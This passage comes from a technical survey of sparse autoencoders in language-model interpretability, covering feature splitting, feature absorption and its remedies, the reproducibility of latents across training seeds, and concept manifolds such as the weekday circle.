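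This dip vanished when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents per text as the largest, which suggests that much of the splitting comes from overly strict sparsity settings. The study used TopK SAEs, which gain nothing by using fewer latents than the limit, whereas an L1 penalty rewards every reduction in total activation. Dorrell calculates that an ideal dictionary under an L1 penalty would stop benefiting from new latents once every reconstruction is within λ/2 of its activation. Reconstructing a blue square from separate "blue" and "square" latents leaves an error of 0.71λ, so adding a "blue square" latent still helps. Dorrell therefore warns against treating feature splitting as evidence that a network doesn't represent the broader category.

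Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs with a fixed sparsity penalty, and the average number of active latents stayed between 42 and 44 from 3,072 latents upwards. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. The Einstein latent might therefore be a combination of features that a less strict SAE would separate. It is hard to know in advance how strict an SAE should be, though, and a penalty can also be too weak. In a toy task with known features, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that the number of features found levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough, but otherwise kept growing.

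Some of the agreement between dictionary sizes may also hold only for simple features. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that, in a model of chemical structures, over 80% of the first-layer latents recurred almost unchanged in a dictionary twice the size. First layers mostly handle low-level properties, which are the most likely to have one obvious description.

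Peng and colleagues' results conflict less with those of Leask and colleagues than they seem to, because the two groups measured different things. Peng and colleagues measured how many latents of a small dictionary survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues measured how many latents of a larger dictionary are new or composite. About 70% of the small dictionary's 4,096 latents survive, which is roughly 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The other 98% could still be atoms, molecules or something else. Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, so their decompositions can't show whether those latents would divide further. They do report that the directions for different word beginnings overlap much less in the largest SAE, as one would expect if molecules had broken up.

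Peng and colleagues checked whether SAEs recover broad and narrow features together, using labels for the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. Each set of labels is a tree, so none of them tests cross-cutting categories. Success on these labels shows that a large dictionary can contain both "dog" and "greyhound", but not that it keeps "German" and "scientist" separate when it also has a latent for Einstein. A set of people labelled by nationality, profession and fame would test that directly.

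### Choosing a size

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. They tested how well a single latent could classify texts, for example by language or by whether a product review was positive, and found no consistent relation between accuracy and dictionary size. When they removed concepts by switching off latents, larger SAEs tended to do worse, though not at every increase in size. Both experiments used GPT-2 small, and the study included no very large SAEs.

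Peng and colleagues would instead make the dictionary larger and allow more active latents, hoping that one SAE will eventually contain both broad and narrow features. Researchers would then not have to choose a level of detail, but anyone monitoring a model for references to Germany would still have to check that "German" has its own latent and that this latent fires on text about Einstein.

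## Do dictionary methods work only if concepts form a tree?

To notice that a "German" latent fails to fire on Einstein, a researcher has to know which inputs should activate it, and for most concepts nobody has a reliable list. Spelling is an exception, since everyone agrees on which words start with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) used spelling to show that such failures are common. It introduced the term "absorption" for cases in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its role.

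### The latent that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B with the first letters of a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and asked for the first letter of another, such as "dog". They trained linear probes to read that letter from the activation at the last word. For each letter, they then picked the SAE latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe's direction, and tested the latent and the probe on words that the probe had not seen. They repeated this for many published SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

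A latent's precision is the share of the words it fires on that start with the letter. Its recall is the share of words starting with the letter that it fires on. No SAE matched the probe. SAEs with few active latents tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have low precision and high recall.

Low recall can be harmless when latents split a letter between them, as in one SAE that had a latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. In a stranger case, an SAE on the model's third layer had a latent that detected words starting with S fairly well but did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

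The direction of the "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues then switched latents off and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the S component from its direction before switching the latent off, so the model was using that component to identify the word's first letter.

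To measure how often this happens, they looked at words that the probe got right but on which none of the letter's own latents fired. They counted a word as absorbed if some other latent had a small similarity to the probe and clearly the largest effect when switched off. This undercounts absorption because it misses cases in which several latents share the role or the main latent fires weakly. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported absorption rates of 19% on Gemma 2 2B and 15% on Llama 3 8B, but less than 1% on Qwen3 8B. Width may matter less if the SAE can also use more latents at a time, as in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

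### Why a gap lowers the loss

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction w₁ and "the word short" by a direction w₂. Both have length one, they are at right angles, and w₂ never occurs without w₁. The activation for "short" is then w₁ + w₂, and the activation for any other S word includes w₁ alone. Two dictionaries reconstruct all of this exactly:

| | Plain | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
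| Direction of the S latent | w₁ | w₁ |
| Direction of the "short" latent | w₂ | (w₁ + w₂)/√2 |
| Strengths on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| L0 on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

The encoder can easily produce the gap. If the row for the S latent changes from w₁ to w₁ − w₂, the latent still outputs 1 on other S words but outputs 0 on "short".

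Training can also reach complete absorption gradually, because the L1 penalty falls as absorption increases. If the "short" latent absorbs a share α of the S direction, a formula from Jin and colleagues gives an L1 of (1 − α) + √(1 + α²), which is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 when α is one half and 1.41 when absorption is complete.

In the coloured-shapes example, merging "blue" and "square" into one latent gave the same gain in sparsity but required an extra latent for every pair. Absorption requires no extra latents, because the "short" latent already exists and only its direction changes. An ordinary SAE therefore does not need concepts to form a tree, and if anything, it is most likely to go wrong when they are strictly nested.

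Chanin and colleagues saw feature absorption in a simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one could occur only together with another, absorption affected that pair, but the SAE still recovered the other two. Absorption also occurred when the nesting was not strict. When the narrower feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at only about two thirds of its usual strength whenever both were present.

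In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) add a reason why training may get stuck. An encoder that can represent a parent concept with one latent covering all its sub-concepts can also move one sub-concept to its own latent and leave the rest on the original. They link such arrangements to points where adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss. Their remedy pulls some latents towards directions known in advance. On synthetic data with 1,000 known features, this raised the share that a TopK SAE recovered from 84.9% to 87.6%, excluding the features supplied. With a real model, the known directions have to come from labelled examples, so the researcher chooses part of the taxonomy.

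### A word with two parents

"Short" starts with S, but it is also a size word, like "tall" and "tiny". Neither category contains the other, so a latent for "short" has two unrelated parents. If the directions for "starts with S", size and "short" are all at right angles, a code that uses all three separately has an L1 of 3. Absorbing one parent into the "short" latent lowers this to 2.41, and absorbing both lowers it to √3, or 1.73.

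One latent could therefore keep both a spelling latent and a meaning latent from firing on the same word. For example, a size latent might fire on "tall" and "tiny" but not on "short", and size would not explain the difference. This is an inference from the derivation. Chanin and colleagues suspected that their "short" latent had also absorbed parts of the word's meaning, but they tested only first letters. A direct test would label the same words by spelling and by meaning, then check whether the latents for both miss the same words.

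### When the general latent replaces the specific ones

The opposite can also happen. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a single latent for a family, such as fruit, is cheaper than separate latents for apple, banana and pear. In their model, each member's direction is a shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. If k members are present and each has a latent, the reconstruction is exact and the L0 penalty is λk. If only the shared latent fires, the penalty is λ but the error is α²k. The shared latent is at least as cheap when

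λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two members present and 0.33 with four. With only one member present, the separate latent always has the lower loss. The formula therefore does not apply to "short", and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues state that it does not predict the kind of absorption Chanin and colleagues measured. The formula also omits a third option, a latent for the exact combination of members, which would have no error and a penalty of only λ if the dictionary had room for it.

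In simulations, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. But the simulations compared the losses of the same two options as the formula, so they mostly confirm the algebra. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained SAEs, the results matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160M, is mixed. The preregistered test gave a correlation of +0.41, when the theory required −0.6 or lower, and the number of words in each family explained most of that result. A later measure compares how well the SAE's directions match the family and its members. It was fixed before being applied to new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. This second result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and a measure designed after the first test failed.

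### Nested dictionaries and penalties for overlap

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a set of dictionaries trained together, in which the smallest uses the first few latents, the next uses those and some more, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), this encourages general latents early in the order and specialised ones later.

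Suppose the S latent is in the small dictionary and the "short" latent is only in the large one. If the S latent does not fire on "short", the small dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. Not firing still lowers the L1 term by 0.59λ, but that no longer offsets the extra error unless the penalty is very strong. The method relies on general concepts ending up earlier in the order than the specific ones that might absorb them.

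Jin and colleagues do without an order. Their method, C²R, finds the latent with the most similar direction to each latent and adds a penalty for the pair:

ρ²(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖)

Here ρ is the similarity of the two directions, and ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of a latent's squared strengths over a batch of inputs. Take a batch with two occurrences of "short" and eight other S words. The total L1 is 12 for the plain code and 10.8 for the absorbed one, so an ordinary SAE would favour absorption. The sum of the two batch norms is 4.58 for the plain code and 4.83 for the absorbed one, so the norms favour the plain code. If "short" were more common than all other S words together, the norms would favour absorption too. The factor ρ² would still count against absorption, since it is zero for the plain directions and one half for the absorbed ones. Jin and colleagues derived a general condition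 for the norms to work against absorption, and it held for 88% of the absorbed pairs they checked.

C²R penalizes overlapping directions on the assumption that overlap is a sign of redundancy. The penalty therefore pushes the latents for "German" and "Austrian" apart even if the model's own directions for them really do overlap. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

The comparison covered several designs with 65,536 latents. Batch TopK, the baseline, limits the average number of active latents over a batch. OrtSAE penalises similar directions without the batch norms. Fidelity is 1 if the model's predictions stay the same when reconstructions replace its activations, and 0 if the reconstructions do no better than deleting the activations.

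| Design | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Absorption, Qwen3 8B | Fidelity, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0.962 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.960 |

Jin and colleagues describe C²R as having the lowest absorption, but in their results Matryoshka SAEs have lower absorption on two of the three models. They also stress that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less faithfully, which is true, but the difference on Gemma is tiny. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises another problem with the nested design, which does not ensure that the same useful features reappear at different sparsity levels.

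C²R reduced absorption but did not clearly improve the separation of cross-cutting properties. Jin and colleagues also ran a benchmark that tests whether a researcher can change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing another, such as its language. C²R scored about the same as the baseline.

### One parent or several

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the SAE. Each latent has at most one parent and can fire only if its parent fires. Training uses a nested reconstruction loss like Matryoshka's and periodically moves unused latents to new parents. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and less than TopK SAEs, with better reconstruction than either. However, many of their latents never fire, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

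They also found that firing together is not enough to make one latent the parent of another. In one of their SAEs, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it looked like the parent of a latent for political words. So they also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept.

A tree of latents can represent an object with two parents, such as the wooden spoon, because latents on different branches can fire together. But a latent whose category lies inside two others, such as one for wooden spoons or for the word "short", can have only one parent in the tree. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", the S latent has to fire whenever the "short" latent does, so the S latent can't have a gap there. The tree doesn't require this of the size latent. The nested loss may still prevent a gap in the size latent if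 that latent is at an earlier level than "short", but if both are at the same level, the gap can remain. This too is an inference from the design. Matryoshka SAEs are more flexible, since a later latent can fire with any number of earlier ones.

In a lattice, by contrast, a group can have several parents. For example, "wooden kitchen things" lies under both "kitchen" and "from a tree". The eight household objects give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groups, because function, origin and appearance can each take one of two values or be left open. The earlier tree of these objects, with function at the top, contains only 15 of those groups.

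Six latents are enough to define all 27 groups, because each group consists of the objects on which certain latents fire together. An ordinary SAE therefore already implies a lattice, but the lattice is wrong in places if a latent fails to fire on an object that has its feature. If the latent for "from a tree" does not fire on the spoon, the spoon drops out of four of its eight groups.

### Is absorption a mistake?

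The latent's not firing on "short" is a failure only if the model has a category of words that start with S. The model may sort words differently, in which case absorption shows only that its categories differ from the researcher's labels. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. In 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they looked for the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the words with a given first letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so its category was closer to "b near the start".

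The SAEs did not preserve the tree of spellings either. Words that start with "tw" are a subset of those that start with "t", but the "t" and "w" latents both covered them. These latents partly overlap, whereas a tree would have to put "tw" under only one of them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that 99.99% of absorbing latents neither contain the general latent nor lie inside it. Part of this result is true by definition, because an absorbing latent fires where the general one does not and so cannot lie inside it. A more informative result is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire do not start with the relevant letter. Many of these latents represent words or stems, often together with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Much absorption may therefore happen between cross-cutting categories, one based on spelling and the other on meaning. A tree-shaped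 SAE is a poor remedy for this, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest lattice-shaped or graph-shaped SAEs instead, though they do not specify a design.

Differences in labelling can't explain every case. In the simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the correct features were known and the SAE still absorbed one of them. For "short", the model's answer depended on the same S direction that the probe had found for other words, but the SAE put that shared direction inside a latent for one word. For most other absorbed words, nobody has checked whether the model treats them as members of the general category.

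The sparsity setting also affects how two latents appear to be related. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that as SAEs used more latents at a time, the chance that a general latent fired along with a more specific one rose from 41% to 91% and then to 99%. The pair looked like absorption at 41% and like a parent and its child at 91%. At 99%, the general latent had become so broad that it was polysemantic.

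## Do repeated training runs find the same features?

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary and how many latents can be active at once, so two dictionaries that differ in these settings may just describe a network at different levels of detail. But researchers have no reason to prefer one seed, the random starting point of a training run, to another. If the activations determined one correct set of features and SAEs found it, a new seed would change only the order of the latents.

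Leask and colleagues found an encouraging 94% match between two SAEs of the same size on GPT-2 small. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of a larger model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and the two shared only 30% of their latents.

### Measuring agreement

Latents come in no particular order, so comparing two runs requires pairing their latents first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They paired the latents once by encoder row and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, 42% of 32,768 latents passed this test. The similarities formed two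 clusters, one of close counterparts and one of poor matches.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. These latents were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent assigned to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words.

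Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They also pair decoder directions one to one, but they report the average similarity of the pairs, which reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. This is hard to compare with a share of 42%. An average of 0.80 could mean that all the latents pass a threshold of 0.7, if every pair has a similarity of 0.8, or that only half do, if half the pairs are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.6.

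The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap, though. In the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, about 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so most latents had a recognisable counterpart. Their dictionary was half the size of the one with 42% agreement and was trained on activations from a different part of the model. They had also picked the training settings that gave the best agreement. Similarity was higher for common latents, averaging 0.96 for the 33 that fired most often and 0.51 for the 127 that fired least.

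The largest study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, it counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. Most latents were near one extreme, with 52% reappearing in at least 95% of runs and 10% in at most 5%. The remaining 38% were in between, so the latents do divide into stable and unstable ones, but not very cleanly.

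A threshold of 0.7 is also generous, since it allows two directions to differ by up to about 45 degrees. In the coloured-shapes example, the direction for "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 with the direction for "blue". All nine colour-shape pairs would therefore count as reappearing in a dictionary that contains only separate colours and shapes, although the two dictionaries correspond to different ways of sorting the objects.

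Nelson and colleagues measured how much SAEs with similar dictionaries disagree about which latents are active. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 40 latents active at a time, the directions of paired latents had an average similarity of 0.81. But on a typical token, only about 23 of the 40 active latents in one SAE had an active partner in the other. Someone who explained the model's behaviour on that token by listing active latents would give a substantially different list after retraining the SAE.

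Disagreement between seeds doesn't prove there is no correct set of features either. Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 80 known features. When the SAEs had 160 latents, the best match for each true feature had an average similarity of 0.95, so they had found nearly all of the features. Yet the similarity between runs averaged only 0.77, because each run used its spare latents differently.

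### Which settings make seeds agree?

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries agree less across training runs when they are larger or have more active latents. Peng and colleagues recommended both changes to preserve broad latents alongside narrow ones, so these settings may improve one kind of stability while reducing another. Longer training helps up to a point. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of latents that almost never reappeared across runs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

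They also compared several designs, all with 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a latent "stable" if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
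| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 design is the most reproducible and the least accurate. But more accurate designs aren't always less stable. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the least strict TopK SAE and has a third as many unstable latents.

Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 SAEs agree more than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the opposite, probably because many latents in their L1 SAEs hardly ever fired. Such latents match poorly and lower the average. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss that brings unused latents back into use, which may have prevented this.

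### What the stable and unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable latents matter by switching off random sets of stable or unstable latents and measuring the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents fire less than half as often as stable ones, so they switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Switching off the stable ones still caused far more damage. Most of what an SAE contributes to reconstruction and prediction therefore comes from latents that another run would probably find too.

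Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. A language model wrote descriptions of the latents, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" for an unstable one and "the phrase 'no longer'" for a stable one. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

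Unstable latents are more likely than stable ones to be about spelling, but stable latents are so much more numerous that most spelling latents at the two extremes are reproducible. Among latents with good descriptions, about 740 stable ones have descriptions that mention a substring, compared with about 400 unstable ones. The higher rate among unstable latents therefore doesn't show that sorting words by spelling, unlike sorting them by use, is an accident of the seed.

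Unstable latents are not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions of variation among the unstable latents of one SAE and used them to approximate the unstable latents of another. This worked almost as well as using the second SAE's own main directions. The individual latents had changed, but the region of activation space that they covered had not. (On a GPT-2 with random weights, by contrast, few latents were stable at all.)

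That region is large, however. The unstable latents occupy roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, by a measure of how evenly the directions spread out, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. So many dimensions presumably hold many concepts. The result shows that the unstable latents share structure across seeds, but it doesn't identify any one concept whose latents have been rearranged.

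### Weekdays on a circle

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of why seeds disagree. Many concepts vary along a curved, low-dimensional surface in activation space, called a manifold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Colours form a bowl and years form a helix. The model uses these shapes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's answer shifted smoothly from one day to the other.

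Days of the week arranged in a circle don't fit the idea that each direction represents one concept. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and lies in a plane, with each day at its own angle θ. Two latents at right angles can reconstruct every day, with strengths cos θ and sin θ. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, meaning that a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on a manifold, with no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. (An ordinary SAE would need a third latent or a constant offset, because its strengths can't be negative.) Neither latent means "Monday" or "weekend". Turning both directions by the same angle within the plane gives another pair that captures the circle just as well.

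In tiling, each latent instead covers only part of the manifold. Seven latents, one for each day, can reconstruct the week with one active at a time. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering, because latents for different parts of the circle almost never fire together. In the other form of tiling, dilution, many latents overlap. Several fire on each day, and no small group accounts for the whole circle.

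Sparsity favours tiling, since one active latent is cheaper than two. But if activations can fall anywhere on the circle, tiling needs many latents to be accurate. With one active at a time, keeping the error below a tenth of the radius takes 32 latents, and keeping it below a twentieth takes 63. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature fills d dimensions, only k latents can be active for it, and k is less than d, then the number of latents needed for a relative error ε grows at least as fast as

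(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For the circle, d is 2 and k is 1, so halving the error requires at least twice as many latents, up to a constant. They also prove that an L1 penalty encourages splitting even when any number of latents can be active. If two perpendicular latents already reconstruct everything in the plane, adding a third in any other direction in the plane lowers the best achievable loss, provided the penalty isn't too strong. The third latent gives a shorter path to some activations, as "blue square" did for blue squares.

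Whether several tilings are equally good depends on how the activations are spread. If they lie at exactly seven points on the circle, seven latents with one active at a time have only one perfect solution. If they are spread evenly around the circle, seven evenly spaced latents leave an average error of about 6% of the squared length, wherever the first one points. The loss is then the same for every starting angle, so the seed determines which one a run finds. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many differences between runs arise this way, with different seeds giving different but equally valid decompositions.

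To see which regime SAEs are in, the researchers trained five SAE designs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions, which indicates dilution. Individual directions matched poorly between SAEs, but the SAEs agreed well when the researchers compared only how the latents responded to points on one manifold. This supports the geometric account, although the comparison mixed different designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

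Rotation within a plane can't be the whole explanation. With four evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which is close enough to pass the 0.7 threshold. Rotating a ring of seven latents would therefore never make one count as missing. Best matches of only 0.1 or 0.3 must have another cause, such as surfaces that fill more dimensions or latents that mix parts of several concepts.

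An artificial example by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that such mixing matters. They generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of the features in one plane, so the dictionary had a spark of at most 3. The other 80 features reappeared in almost every run, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane alone would have produced a higher rate, so the latents probably also included directions from outside it. The researchers could partly recover the 20 true directions by grouping inputs on which only one unstable latent fired, so the data contained more information about the true features than the SAEs had extracted.

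### Do the remedies discover an answer or impose one?

The simplest way to make SAEs agree is to train them all from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers. Even perfect agreement obtained this way would not be evidence about the model, so judging a method that increases agreement requires knowing where the agreement comes from.

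Wang and colleagues proposed extending the Matryoshka design so that every latent has its own place in an order. Their theorem shows that this recovers the true features in order of frequency, but it assumes that the directions are already unique. Under that assumption, the ordering determines only the positions of the latents, which measures of similarity ignore. The ordering may still help training. On artificial data with 100 known features, it raised the average similarity to the true directions to 0.81, from 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, agreement improved for roughly the first thousand latents, but over the whole dictionary of 4,096 it was lower than for Matryoshka SAEs.

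Other remedies add a term to the training loss that penalizes some solutions. The L1 penalty in the table is an example, and its risk is that runs with different seeds may learn the same features because the penalty pushes them all towards the same combined latents. Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing the reconstruction error instead, giving more weight to directions in which activations vary little. This reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse.

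Nelson and colleagues designed an SAE to be identifiable. It allows negative strengths, penalises overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and uses a multi-step encoder. They prove that two such SAEs must nearly agree if both reconstruct well, the overlap is small and the combinations of active latents are varied enough. The last condition again excludes pairs like "labrador" and "dog". On artificial data that suited the theory, the average similarity between runs was 0.999, compared with 0.61 for a TopK SAE.

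On Pythia-160M, the full design reconstructed activations best, but its runs agreed slightly less than those of an ordinary TopK SAE (0.80 versus 0.81). Changing the TopK SAE only to allow negative strengths gave the best agreement, 0.87, with about 31 of 40 active latents in common between runs. Nelson and colleagues blame the remaining gap on the difficulty of training. It could also arise because real activations don't come from the kind of dictionary the theory assumes, and the agreement scores don't show which explanation is right.

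Pooling combines the results of separate training runs without changing the training method. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. During this training, some of its latents moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

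Pooling favors features that many runs find, so it removes accidents of a single seed, which helps anyone who wants to reuse descriptions of latents. But it can't remove a bias that every run shares, and it may discard a rare feature that only a few runs found, like the one for Supreme Court citations.

A more radical remedy is to learn groups of directions instead of single ones. In Dalili and Mahdavi's SAE, the latents in each group switch on together, so one group can represent a whole circle. A penalty on the weights shrinks the dimensions that a group doesn't need. They prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses one group, whose directions span exactly the feature's subspace. Rotating the axes within the group gives an equivalent solution, so the method doesn't require an arbitrary choice between rotations.

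They tested it on GPT-2 with 4,096 groups of six latents. The latents that best detected a family, such as weekdays, predicted which member was present with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% for the best ordinary SAE. Complete absorption of first letters fell from 21% to 9%. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and short descriptions predicted the groups' activity less well. Bhalla and colleagues instead search a finished SAE for groups of latents that tend to fire together or exclude each other. This recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour and revealed one for uncertainty in scientific measurements, but they regard the method as a workaround.

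Using groups avoids an arbitrary choice of axes, but researchers still have to decide how broad a feature should be. One of the GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. It could count as one feature for time or as four features that share a group, and a different limit on group size might separate them. Dalili and Mahdavi also acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide meaningful coordinates inside it.

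### Rotated axes and different taxonomies

Bhalla and colleagues claim that different decompositions can be equally valid, while Nelson and colleagues write that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct". These claims can both be right because the first is about how to describe a model's representations and the second is about how the model computes. Two pairs of axes can describe the weekday circle equally well, just as two maps with differently angled grids can both show where the towns are. But if one researcher says that the model computes with a particular axis and another says that it uses a different one instead, at least one of them is wrong.

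Neither pair of axes is a new taxonomy, because turning the axes of the weekday circle changes each day's coordinates but not which days are close together. Sorting the days by name length does give a new taxonomy. It groups Monday, Friday and Sunday, which have six letters each, and so cuts across the division into working days and weekend. No axis in the plane of the circle can separate those three from the rest, because Saturday lies between Friday and Sunday, and Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday lie between Monday and Friday. A model that represents name length therefore needs information from outside that plane.

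Disagreement between seeds is weak evidence that a model uses several taxonomies, because rotated axes or spare latents could also produce it. Finding the same subspace in different runs doesn't show that they found the same categories, either. The nine directions for colour-shape pairs span five of the six dimensions spanned by the six directions for colours and shapes. A test for shared subspaces would therefore show almost complete overlap between the two dictionaries, even though their categories differ.

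Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that a decomposition is the only good one. In the coloured shapes example, every seed could find colour-shape pairs under a strict limit on active latents, but separate colours and shapes under a looser limit.

Researchers have to look at what SAE latents group together to find out whether SAEs represent cross-cutting taxonomies. Bhalla and colleagues did this for calendar years. In most of their SAEs, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. These groupings cross-cut, since 1987 shares its last digit with 1997 and its decade with 1983. The last digit may stand out partly because Llama 3's tokenizer splits "1987" into "198" and "7". Even so, SAEs of different designs learned similar groupings here, and these included both taxonomies.

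## Does a feature keep one meaning in every context?

A latent that fires on 1987, 1997 and 2007 looks mixed to someone who sorts years by decade, but uniform to someone who sorts them by last digit. Whether a latent has one meaning therefore depends partly on how the reader sorts its inputs. It could also depend on the surrounding text, if the model uses the same direction for different properties in different contexts.

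### Unrelated according to which sorting?

Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activity affects the model's behaviour for both. An experiment can test the effect on behaviour, but deciding whether two concepts are distinct requires a list of concepts, which differs between taxonomies.

Suppose a unit fires on the spoon, the whisk, the pencil and the nail from the earlier table of household objects. All four are long, so they belong to one category by appearance. But they are split evenly between kitchen objects and others by function, and between wood and metal by origin. A researcher who considered only function and origin would call the unit polysemantic.

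Some real neurons may be partly like this. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that other researchers found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks do different jobs, but both have a round dial with marks around the edge, so sorting by appearance would group them together, though not obviously with the birds.

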